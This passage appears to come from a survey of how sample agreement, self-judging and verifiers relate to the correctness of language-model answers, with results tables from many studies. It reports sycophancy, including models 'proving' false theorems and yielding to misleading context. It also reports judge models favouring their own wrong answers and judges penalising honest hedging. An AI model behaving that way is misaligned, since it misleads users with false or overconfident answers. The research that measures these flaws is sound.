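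Agreement can also be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy over five samples reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA. Models learn popular misconceptions from human writing and repeat them consistently, so wrong answers were only slightly more spread out than right ones. *SCOPE* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.5 or less in five of six tests where models judged which of two texts was better. With five samples and two options, the agreement rate can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, so it can sort answers into only three levels of confidence.

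### High agreement on hard questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether the majority answer was more often correct when more samples agreed, using questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course collected 265,000 samples from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, taking 50 each time they tested a question. Each participant compared two models or two kinds of prompt on the same questions.

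Agreement between samples was positively correlated with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. These correlations are somewhat stronger than they look because each answer is either right or wrong. If half the answers were right and no scores tied, even a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would reach only about 0.87. The relationship was still moderate at best, and it was weakest for the largest model on both tests.

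The results for GPQA show what this means for a system that trusts any answer with at least 80% agreement:

| Model and prompt | Wrong on all questions | Questions with agreement of at least 80% | Wrong on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

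GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often but was no more accurate than the cheaper mini model. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time, give or take about 8 points. The same figures imply that its other answers were wrong about 65% of the time, so agreement was somewhat informative. But an 80% agreement threshold would still have let through about 70% of its errors. Ding suggests, but did not test, that training after the initial stage may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

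On multiple-choice questions, samples can also agree because the model tends to choose certain option letters. To test this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, put the options in two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each order. The majority answer was the same option text in every order on only 35% of questions for the mini model and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever its text, compared with 25% for an even spread.

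Shuffling also lowered the mini model's accuracy from 50% to 29%, which a preference for certain letters does not explain. The right answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order, so such a preference should have reduced accuracy about as much before shuffling as after. The model may have seen the questions in their original order during training, or the program may have matched letters to options incorrectly. With only 48 questions, the drop could also be due to chance.

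The participants who produced the main data also wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (89% against 82%) at the same accuracy. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025 and does not reason before answering unless told to, so the 48% figure should not be applied to current models.

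In a small check on newer models, each model answered 48 GPQA questions ten times. Answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7 and 43% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This check is too small to rank the models firmly, but an agreement threshold that works for one model may not work for another.

Agreement was more useful for saving computation. In a simulation on the recorded samples, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples and made no more errors.

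### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model gives every time. They took the greedy answer to each question and 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called it a *self-consistent error*. The answer 1932 on the bridge question would almost never qualify, because all 15 samples would give it only about once in 8,000 attempts. If the user's remark raised its probability in each sample to 98%, it would qualify 74% of the time.

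Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. A higher temperature would probably have made some of these errors vary between samples.

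Tan and colleagues then tested whether several methods could tell each kind of error from right answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. This drop follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors, which have no spread. Some of the right answers did vary, so a measure of spread was bound to do badly.

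The results for methods that do not use agreement are more informative. One method used the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. Its AUROC fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75. Another trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86, so that activity still contained some evidence of the error that the model's answers did not show.

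A model can also give the right answer in every sample and still be misled by added context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 samples. Misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced its accuracy on these questions from 100% to 33.8%. In later tests on four models, a single misleading item typically reduced accuracy by only about 10 to 30 points, so the effect depends heavily on the context. Agreement measured on a neutral question is a poor guide to how a model will answer once a user has suggested something false.

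### How reasoning concentrates errors

Tan and colleagues did not establish why models repeat the same errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi tested whether reasoning before answering could be one cause. Models that reason usually also differ from other models in size and training, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. Althoubi therefore used two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off using the same weights. He drew eight samples for each of 1,171 problems in five tests.

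The main measure was the *collision index*, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. For a question with n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, it is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ - 1) / (n(n - 1))

Suppose six of eight samples on the bridge question are wrong. Four of them give 1932, and the other two wrong samples each give a different year. The index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six gave 1932 and 0 if all six gave different years. Althoubi averaged the index over all questions with at least two wrong samples.

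The table shows this average for each test. The last two columns show how often fewer than half of the samples were right, which Althoubi calls the "danger zone".

| Test | Collision index, 8B model, off → on | Collision index, 32B model, off → on | Danger zone, 8B model, off → on | Danger zone, 32B model, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
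| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was on. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 attempts. However, the comparisons are not fully independent because they involve only two models. Several of the individual differences are also small enough to be due to chance, so the main evidence is that all ten are in the same direction.

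Question difficulty is unlikely to explain the rise in the index. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the questions that still produced two wrong answers were harder, and errors on hard questions might cluster anyway. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the analysis using only questions with at least two wrong samples in both modes. One comparison had too few such questions, but the index rose in the other nine, and the median increase was nearly the same (0.124 instead of 0.133). A preference for certain option letters is also an unlikely explanation, since the models had the same weights and saw the same options in both modes.

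Voting removed a similar or larger share of errors for reasoning models than for models without reasoning, although more concentrated errors should make it less useful. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the single-sample errors in both groups. On the other four tests together, voting removed 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the rest. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by an average of only 1.1 points for the four reasoning models, compared with 3.5 points for the four models without reasoning, but the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time and so had less to gain.

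Overall accuracy barely drops because, although reasoning makes errors more alike, it reduces the number of questions on which a wrong answer can win the vote. On average, this danger zone shrank from 36.9% of questions to 13.6%. Outside it, voting almost never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

When only a minority of samples are right, the right answer can still win the vote if the wrong samples are split among different answers. Among questions with one to three right samples out of eight, the right answer won 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

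The concentration of errors matters more for confidence scores, because a reasoning model's remaining mistakes tend to come with higher agreement. For the 8B model, turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four tests combined. The 32B model showed the same pattern, although the direction varied between individual tests. Agreement was still a useful signal in every case.

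Some of the low scores on multiple-choice tests come from lucky guesses, which no measure based on the model's output can tell from unlucky ones. If a model with accuracy a either knows the answer or guesses among options with a chance rate of c, it knows a share K = (a - c) / (1 - c) of the answers. The highest possible AUROC is then

K / a + ½ × (1 - K) × c / a

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of its GPQA answers right, so by this formula about half of its right answers were guesses and the limit was 0.735. Its agreement rate scored 0.605, which is poor, but not as poor as it would be if the limit were 1.

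### Weighting votes by confidence

If some samples are more trustworthy than others, it seems sensible to give them more weight. A weighted vote multiplies each vote by a confidence score wᵢ:

returned answer = arg max over y of Σᵢ wᵢ × 1[yᵢ = y]

Althoubi tried six ways of weighting the samples' votes, including by the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words such as "maybe". A seventh method combined all six. Eight models and five tests gave 280 combinations of method, model and test. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce up to 14.

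The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases, and it was right in 56.3% of the others. On MATH-500, the largest test, the average gain was 0.15 points. The tests could not detect very small effects, so they do not prove that weighting has no benefit.

Weighting the votes changes so little because the samples in the minority must outweigh a larger number of samples. To overturn a five-to-three vote, their average weight must be more than 1.67 times that of the majority. To overturn a seven-to-one vote, it must be more than seven times as large. If all eight samples agree, no set of weights can change the result. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from weighting votes by stated confidence. Neither experiment tested methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote.

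A score that works for one model may also mislead with another. When Althoubi fitted the combined method, the probability of the answer's tokens got a positive weight for the 8B model with reasoning off and a negative weight with reasoning on. Althoubi concludes that high probability predicts error when the model reasons, but the negative weight doesn't establish this. The fit included five other related scores, and a score that predicts right answers on its own can still get a negative weight when fitted alongside related ones.

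### Recalibrating agreement

If agreement exceeds accuracy on average, a developer can correct it using a separate set of questions with known answers. The developer samples the model on these questions and records each one's agreement rate and whether the majority answer was right. *Isotonic regression* then fits a step-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from agreement and never falls as agreement rises. For a new question, the system reports the accuracy the curve predicts instead of the raw agreement rate. In Ding's data, for example, GPT-4.1 would report about 52% for GPQA answers with high agreement.

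Zollo and colleagues calibrate confidence scores without known answers. For each held-out question, they draw two samples and record only whether the two match. One match or mismatch is weak evidence about a single question, but results from many questions show how often answers with a given score are repeated. From these results they fit a curve that converts a score for one sample, such as the token probabilities of the whole response, into its expected agreement with another sample. This reduced the average calibration error of the token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069. Once the curve is fitted, each new question needs only one sample.

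A curve fitted this way is calibrated to agreement, which may differ from accuracy. Let S be the probability that another sample would match the answer, C the reported confidence, and Z equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zollo and colleagues show that

|E[Z | C] - C| ≤ |E[S | C] - C| + |E[Z - S | C]|

The left side is the calibration error for answers reported with confidence C. More held-out questions can shrink the first term on the right. The second term is the average gap between accuracy and agreement, which unlabelled data cannot reduce. This fits the paper's results, in which a version trained with known answers did only slightly better in mathematics (0.038 against 0.045) but clearly better on general questions (0.064 against 0.094).

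Recalibration also depends on how closely the held-out questions and model resemble the ones in use. In Althoubi's study, a combination of scores fitted on Gemma-3 models had a calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo-3 models, compared with 0.097 when fitted on Olmo-3.

### Abstaining when agreement is low

A system can also decline to answer when agreement between its samples falls below a threshold. Researchers then compare its *risk*, the error rate among the questions it answers, with the share of questions it answers. They usually call this share coverage, but *answer rate* is clearer because coverage can also mean pass@N, which is unrelated.

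The following table is an invented example with 100 held-out questions. The last two columns show the results if the system answers only the questions in that row and the rows above it.

| Agreement | Questions | Right | Recalibrated confidence | Answer rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 40% | 15% |
| 80 to 99% | 25 | 18 | 72% | 65% | 20% |
| 60 to 79% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 85% | 27% |
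| Below 60% | 15 | 4 | 27% | 100% | 34% |

Raising the threshold from zero to 100% cuts the risk from 34% to 15%. The system withholds 28 wrong answers, but also 32 right ones. Sethi (2026) points out in *Consistency Is Not Correction* that withholding answers can make the remaining ones more accurate but can never increase the number of right answers.

The recalibrated figures help in choosing the threshold for answering. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three. Answering is worthwhile only if p, the chance of being right, satisfies p - 3(1 - p) > 0, so p must be above 75%. The system should therefore answer only when all samples agree. A system that relied on raw agreement would also have answered all the questions in the second row, which would lose points on average. If a wrong answer loses six points, p must be above 86%, and the system should not answer any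 of the questions.

Instead of abstaining, a system could replace an answer that has low agreement. Sethi gives a formula for the resulting change in accuracy. Let e be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, r the chance that a replacement corrects a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one:

change in accuracy = share of answers flagged × (e × r - (1 - e) × h)

If the replacement is another sample from the same prompt, the gain is zero on average. On the bridge question, e is 0.7, r is 0.3 and h is 0.7, so the expression in brackets is 0.7 × 0.3 - 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The same happens on any question if the original answer and its replacement are independent draws. In one of Sethi's tests with a small model, agreement between answers to reworded prompts separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990. Yet acting on that agreement changed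 none of the outcomes and used more than four times as many calls to the model.

None of these methods can remove errors on which all samples agree. In the invented example, recalibration gives all 40 unanimous answers 85% confidence, including the six wrong ones. That is more honest than reporting 100%, but it does not show which six are wrong. With abstention, the system must keep or drop all 40 together, so the risk cannot fall below 15% unless the system stops answering altogether.

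Separating the six from the other 34 requires evidence other than agreement. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's internal activity. Combining this probe with one trained on the first model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding found more overlap on GPQA, where GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Some of that overlap is coincidence because each question has only three wrong options, but Ding estimated that chance and letter preferences would account for fewer than five of the ten.

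## Models that judge their own answers

A model's judgment of its own answers can provide evidence besides agreement among them. After writing eight candidates, the model can read them and choose one, so it could return 1937 even if most of the candidates are 1932. This helps only if the model can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

### Ways of choosing

In the simplest procedure, a program shows the model the question and one candidate answer, asks for a mark out of ten, and repeats this for every candidate. It then returns the candidate with the highest mark. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares this method with other selection rules.

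*P(True)* is a finer score. It is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is true. If *P(True)* is 0.7 for the candidate answer 1932 and 0.6 for 1937, the program returns 1932.

In a pairwise tournament, the model compares two candidates at a time and the winner goes on to the next round. A knockout among N candidates takes N - 1 comparisons. Comparing every pair takes N(N - 1)/2, which is 120 for 16 candidates. Models often favour whichever candidate comes first in the prompt, so well-designed programs run each comparison in both orders.

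Choosing by token-level certainty needs no further questions, because the program already has the probabilities from which it drew each token. One version averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, instead used the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. For a response of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, their score is

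self-certainty = -(1 / nV) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢ(j))

where pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i. The score is 0 if all tokens are equally likely at every step, and it rises as the probability concentrates on a few of them. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a step with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51.

The model can also read all the candidates in one prompt. In *universal self-consistency*, it picks the candidate most consistent with the others, which works even for essays and programs, where counting identical answers does not. Kang and colleagues cite a test in which this method became less accurate on GSM8K when the number of candidates rose from eight to 16. Some systems let the model write a new answer after reading the candidates. That answer can be right even if every candidate was wrong, so coverage no longer limits accuracy. However, the model can also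 read a set of correct candidates and still write a wrong answer.

### The break-even rate

Let p be the accuracy of a single sample on a question, and let s be the share of pools containing a right answer from which the judge picks one. The returned answer is right with probability s times the coverage, 1 - (1 - p)^N. This beats a single sample only if

s > p / (1 - (1 - p)^N)

On the bridge question with four candidates, the threshold is 0.3 / 0.76, or about 39%. A random choice meets it exactly, because a random candidate is right as often as a single sample. A judge that picks 1937 in fewer than 39% of the pools that contain it is therefore right less often than a single sample.

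For a whole test, the threshold is average accuracy divided by average coverage. If a model gets one question right 60% of the time and always gets another wrong, its coverage is lower for the same average accuracy, so its judge must pick a right answer in 62% of the pools that contain one.

Selection increases sycophancy if the judge picks 1932 in more than 57% of the pools that contain it. A judge can exceed both this threshold and the one for accuracy. If it rejected most of the scattered errors and returned 1937 in 35% of cases and 1932 in 60%, accuracy and sycophancy would each rise by five points.

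In a tournament, small differences in the judge's ability add up. Suppose the judge picks the right answer over a wrong one with probability w, independently in each comparison. If a share p of the candidates entering a round are right, the expected share after it is

p + p(1 - p)(2w - 1)

The share rises every round if w is above one half and falls if w is below. The table shows this for the bridge question, where a single sample is right 30% of the time.

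| Chance of picking right over wrong (w) | Accuracy with 4 candidates | Accuracy with 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 57% | 84% |

A tournament converges on the answer the judge prefers, which may differ from the most common answer that a majority vote would select. Self-judging can therefore correct a mistake that most samples share, provided that the model rejects that mistake when judging.

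### Judging against counting

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested whether a model chooses among its own answers better than a majority vote does. Three small Qwen2.5 models each wrote eight solutions to each of 300 problems, 150 from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. Each model then read its eight solutions to a problem and chose the one it judged most likely to be correct. Mirzaei took the majority vote over the same eight solutions, so the two methods differed only in how they selected the final answer. The single-sample figures come from a separate set of 16 samples per problem.

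| Model and test | Single sample | Model's choice from 8 | Majority vote over the same 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The model's choice stayed within four points of a single sample in every test, which is close to the break-even rate. Differences this small could be due to chance. The vote was clearly better than the model's choice for the two smaller models, but not for the 7B model, where the gap was at most two points.

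Position bias explains much of the result for the 1.5B model, which chose the first candidate about three-quarters of the time. Always choosing the first candidate is the same as returning a single sample. The model was no better at judging one answer at a time. When tested with a method that retries only if the model rejects its own answer, the model approved its answers to all 300 problems, including 120 wrong ones.

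Mirzaei used only one judging prompt, and a prompt that scored each solution separately might have worked better. The models tested were also far smaller than current leading ones. The gap between judging and counting shrank at 7B, and Mirzaei cites earlier work in which a verifier trained for the task beat voting at about that size.

### The model's own probabilities

P(True) can do slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) tested it with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. They drew 128 samples per question at a high temperature of 1.5, divided them into 16 groups of eight, and took the most frequent answer in each group. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.47 on these answers, where 0.5 is chance. The quarter of answers with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of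 the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. A score based on agreement within each group reached an AUROC of 0.70.

Sakai and colleagues attribute the failure to this model and setting. Even there, P(True) was somewhat informative, and its AUROC rose to 0.61 when they averaged it over eight values. AUROC across many questions is also an imperfect guide to how well a score selects answers. A score can have a high AUROC because it is high for easy questions and low for hard ones, but to choose among candidates it must differ between right and wrong answers to the same question.

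*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares ways of choosing among 32 samples on questions where at least one sample was right and at least one was wrong. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, choosing by the model's own log-probability was about as accurate as a majority vote (75.7% against 75.3%). On GSM8K, it was much less accurate (63.1% against 75.4%). The paper's other figures imply that a random choice would have been right about 57% of the time on Countdown and 66% on GSM8K, so choosing by log-probability was no better than chance on GSM8K.

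When Kang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the MATH benchmark, the average probability of the sampled tokens did not clearly separate right responses from wrong ones, and it favoured responses that contained no answer. Self-certainty separated them better, but choosing the response with the highest self-certainty was still less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of samples.

Kang and colleagues therefore combined self-certainty with voting. Their method ranks the N responses by self-certainty and gives the response with rank r a weight of (N - r + 1)^k in the vote. If k is 0, this is a plain majority vote, and if k is very large, the top response always wins. With eight responses and k = 1, the weights run from 8 down to 1, so if the top three responses agree, their 21 votes beat the 15 votes of the other five. Kang and colleagues report that this method consistently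 beat a plain majority vote on reasoning tests, whereas Althoubi found no significant gain from any of seven other ways of weighting votes. The developer has to tune k, which may account for part of the difference.

### False theorems

The most direct evidence on self-judging and sycophancy comes from *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025), a test of 504 false theorems based on problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini each problem with its solution and told it to rewrite the problem to ask for a proof of something plausible but false. For example, one problem asks for the difference between the greatest and least possible areas of a hexagon, and the false version asks for a proof that the difference is 40. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined the false statements and discarded those that were meaningless or too easy to spot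 as false.

Petrov and colleagues count a response as sycophantic if it misses the flaw and presents a proof of the false statement. They do not count responses that detect the error or prove the original theorem instead. They labeled each response by a vote across three calls to GPT-5-mini, which agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250. Among ten models, sycophancy rates ranged from 29.0% for GPT-5 to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

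Some of this is mathematical failure rather than deference to the user. GPT-5 accepted the false version of a proof problem 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original, and 47.7% of the time when it could not.

Petrov and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models in a knockout tournament, where each model judged four of its own responses. They compared this with an iterative agent, in which the model writes one solution, then repeatedly checks and revises it.

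| Method | Sycophancy, Qwen3-4B | Sycophancy, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 55.6% | 65.1% |
| Self-judged tournament of four | 50.2% | 56.5% |
| Iterative self-checking | 43.1% | 57.5% |

The tournament cut sycophancy by 5.4 points for the small model and 8.6 for the large one, but both rates remained far above what a perfect judge would achieve. Such a judge would return a sycophantic response only if all four candidates were sycophantic. For the 4B model, that would happen close to 43% of the time, so the tournament achieved less than half of the possible reduction.

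The limit is high because sycophancy clusters on certain problems. All four of the 4B model's candidates were sycophantic on about 40% of problems, where no way of choosing among them could have helped. If the model had accepted every false theorem with the same probability of 55.6%, all four would have been sycophantic on only 10% of problems.

These judges reduced sycophancy, so they did not favour sycophantic answers on balance, although Petrov and colleagues conclude that judges often prefer them to truthful ones. The figures imply that the 4B model picked a non-sycophantic response from about 87% of the pools that contained one, above the rate of about 78% at which sycophancy would have stayed the same. It therefore did better than a random choice, but still picked a sycophantic response in about 13% of those pools.

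For the 4B model, the iterative agent did about as well as a perfect judge choosing among four candidates, with a similar amount of computation. This is possible because revision can produce a response that was not in any pool of candidates. For the 235B model, the one-point difference between revising and choosing is well within the margin of error, so the evidence that revising is better comes from a single small model.

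Choosing by stated confidence did worse. Petrov and colleagues drew 16 responses from each Qwen model, asked for a numerical confidence in each, and returned either the most or the least confident one. They tested the least confident response because a model might be less confident when it has detected a mistake by the user. Returning that response cut the 235B model's sycophancy by 6.4 points. The other three combinations of model and rule had little effect or made sycophancy worse.

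A further test on five models was consistent with these weak results. Both Qwen models stated higher confidence in sycophantic responses than in honest ones, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 did the opposite. The stated confidence of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, distinguished the two no better than chance. The 4B model's token-level certainty was slightly higher for honest responses, the reverse of its stated confidence, but it distinguished the two even less well.

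Prompting DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it reduced its sycophancy by 34.1 points, more than any of these selection rules did.

The two Qwen models are from 2025, so these effects may differ in size in current models. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a later test with 87 false claims based on research papers, and reports that models still frequently claim to prove false statements, although the best model it tested, GPT-5.5, scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

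### Shared blind spots

A model can make a mistake by chance, such as an arithmetic slip in one sample, or because it has learned something false. When it judges its own answers, it has a good chance of catching the slip because it reads the answer afresh. But if it has wrongly learned that a bridge opened in 1932, it will tend to approve that year as well as write it. The judge usually sees the user's message too, so a false claim there can mislead the model both when it answers and when it judges.

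Self-judging may then help on questions where the model is already strong and hurt where it is weak. Suppose that on the easier half of a test, single samples are right 70% of the time, and the judge picks the right answer over a wrong one in 80% of comparisons. On the harder half, both figures are 30%. A knockout tournament among four samples raises accuracy on the easier half to 91% and lowers it on the harder half to 15%. Average accuracy rises only from 50% to 53%, and the errors on the harder half become more consistent.

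*Verification Mirage* (2026) looks for such blind spots in six models that judged answers to questions about medical images. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily the judges accepted each model's errors, all six accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. The paper notes that a familiar writing style, as well as shared gaps in knowledge, could contribute to this.

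In a further experiment, Petrov and colleagues asked a model to propose a theorem, replaced its reply with a false theorem from their test, then asked it for a proof. Sycophancy was up to 15.6 points higher than when the user supplied the same theorem. Models can therefore be less critical of a false statement when it appears to be their own.

### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above those of other models. If the judge wrote all the candidates and overrates them equally, this bias does not change which one wins. It can still inflate the winner's score, which matters if the system shows that score to the user as confidence. When the candidates come from several models, self-preference also affects which answer is chosen.

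A strong model may also have good reason to prefer its own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using mathematics, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. When exactly one of the two answers was right, they called a preference for the judge's own answer legitimate if that answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

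On MATH-500, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in such pairs, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. Across the 11 judges, stronger models tended to prefer their own wrong answers more often. Judges did this less when they wrote a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

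*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier studies did not separate self-preference from a judge's weakness on the questions it gets wrong. A model that cannot solve a problem may pick a wrong solution no matter who wrote it. Isolating self-preference requires checking how often the judge picks another model's wrong answer to the same question. The distinction matters less for selection, because the judge picks a wrong answer in either case.

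Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure judges' bias toward their own answers separately from differences in answer quality. Two other models scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale. The judges then compared pairs of answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. More capable judges were not reliably less biased. Having judges compare the answers on separate criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. But the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, so some of the pairs treated as equal probably differed in quality.

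*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) later found the same bias in answers to medical questions. Eight models each ranked eight answers, including their own. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Even models whose answers were among the weakest showed the bias, so the quality of the answers cannot fully explain it.

Detailed marking criteria do not remove self-preference either, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). One proposed cause is that judges favour text they find predictable. When the paper compared only highly predictable answers, its measure of self-preference, where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 on a programming test but only 1.03 on a health test. Predictability may therefore explain much of the bias on the health test. On the programming test, self-preference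 was stronger when the judge recognised an answer as its own.

### Judges and hedged answers

A judge that avoids picking hedged answers can make a model's answers less honest without making them less accurate. Suppose half of the candidates on the bridge question include a phrase such as "I'm not certain", regardless of which year they give. A judge that chose at random among the unhedged candidates would return a hedged answer only if all four candidates were hedged. The share of hedged answers would fall from 50% to 6%, while accuracy stayed at 30%. If the model hedged more often when it gave 1937, accuracy would fall too.

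Older judge models penalised hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added confident or doubtful phrases to answers without changing their content. The judges were also given a reference answer, so they did not have to recall the facts. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain form, but only 73.7% with hedges added. For Llama-3-8B, the figure fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Confident phrases also lowered acceptance slightly for both judges. Human judges, who marked 100 answers in each form, were almost equally accurate on plain and hedged answers (87.3% and 87.0%).

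The penalty was smaller for GPT-4o when it compared two answers directly. It picked the right answer 93.3% of the time with plain phrasing, and 90.3% when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was assertive. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 52.2%, which is close to guessing.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with newer judges. Another model rewrote 500 pairs of answers to TruthfulQA questions so that the right answer sounded uncertain and the wrong one sounded definite. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. When each judge reviewed its own verdict for bias and then decided again, the figures rose to 99.4%, 96.2% and 96.2%.

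Confident phrasing therefore rarely makes these judges choose a false answer. The comparison cannot show whether the judges remove justified doubt, because every pair had one right answer and one wrong one. Testing that would require pairs of answers with the same content, one hedged and one not, on questions the model often gets wrong.

Fabricated citations misled the same judges far more than a confident tone did. When Yin and colleagues added invented studies and institutions to the wrong answers, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%. Warning the judges about this bias raised their accuracy to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%.

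## External verifiers and the wrong answers they pass

A model that judges its own answers tends to approve its mistakes. An external verifier avoids some of these errors by checking each candidate answer outside the model, for example by running a program or looking up a source. The reliability of a system that returns a candidate that passed depends mostly on how often the verifier passes wrong answers, which ranges from almost never for a proof checker to about half the time in one test of language models as judges.

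| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof is valid for the formal statement | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | What the program does on other inputs |
| Search of sources | A source appears to support the answer | Whether the source is right and concerns the same thing |
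| Trained answer checker | Another model judged the answer to be right | Whether the answer is right |

The table runs roughly from most to least trustworthy, but a good archive may be a better check than a careless set of tests.

### The accuracy of an accepted answer

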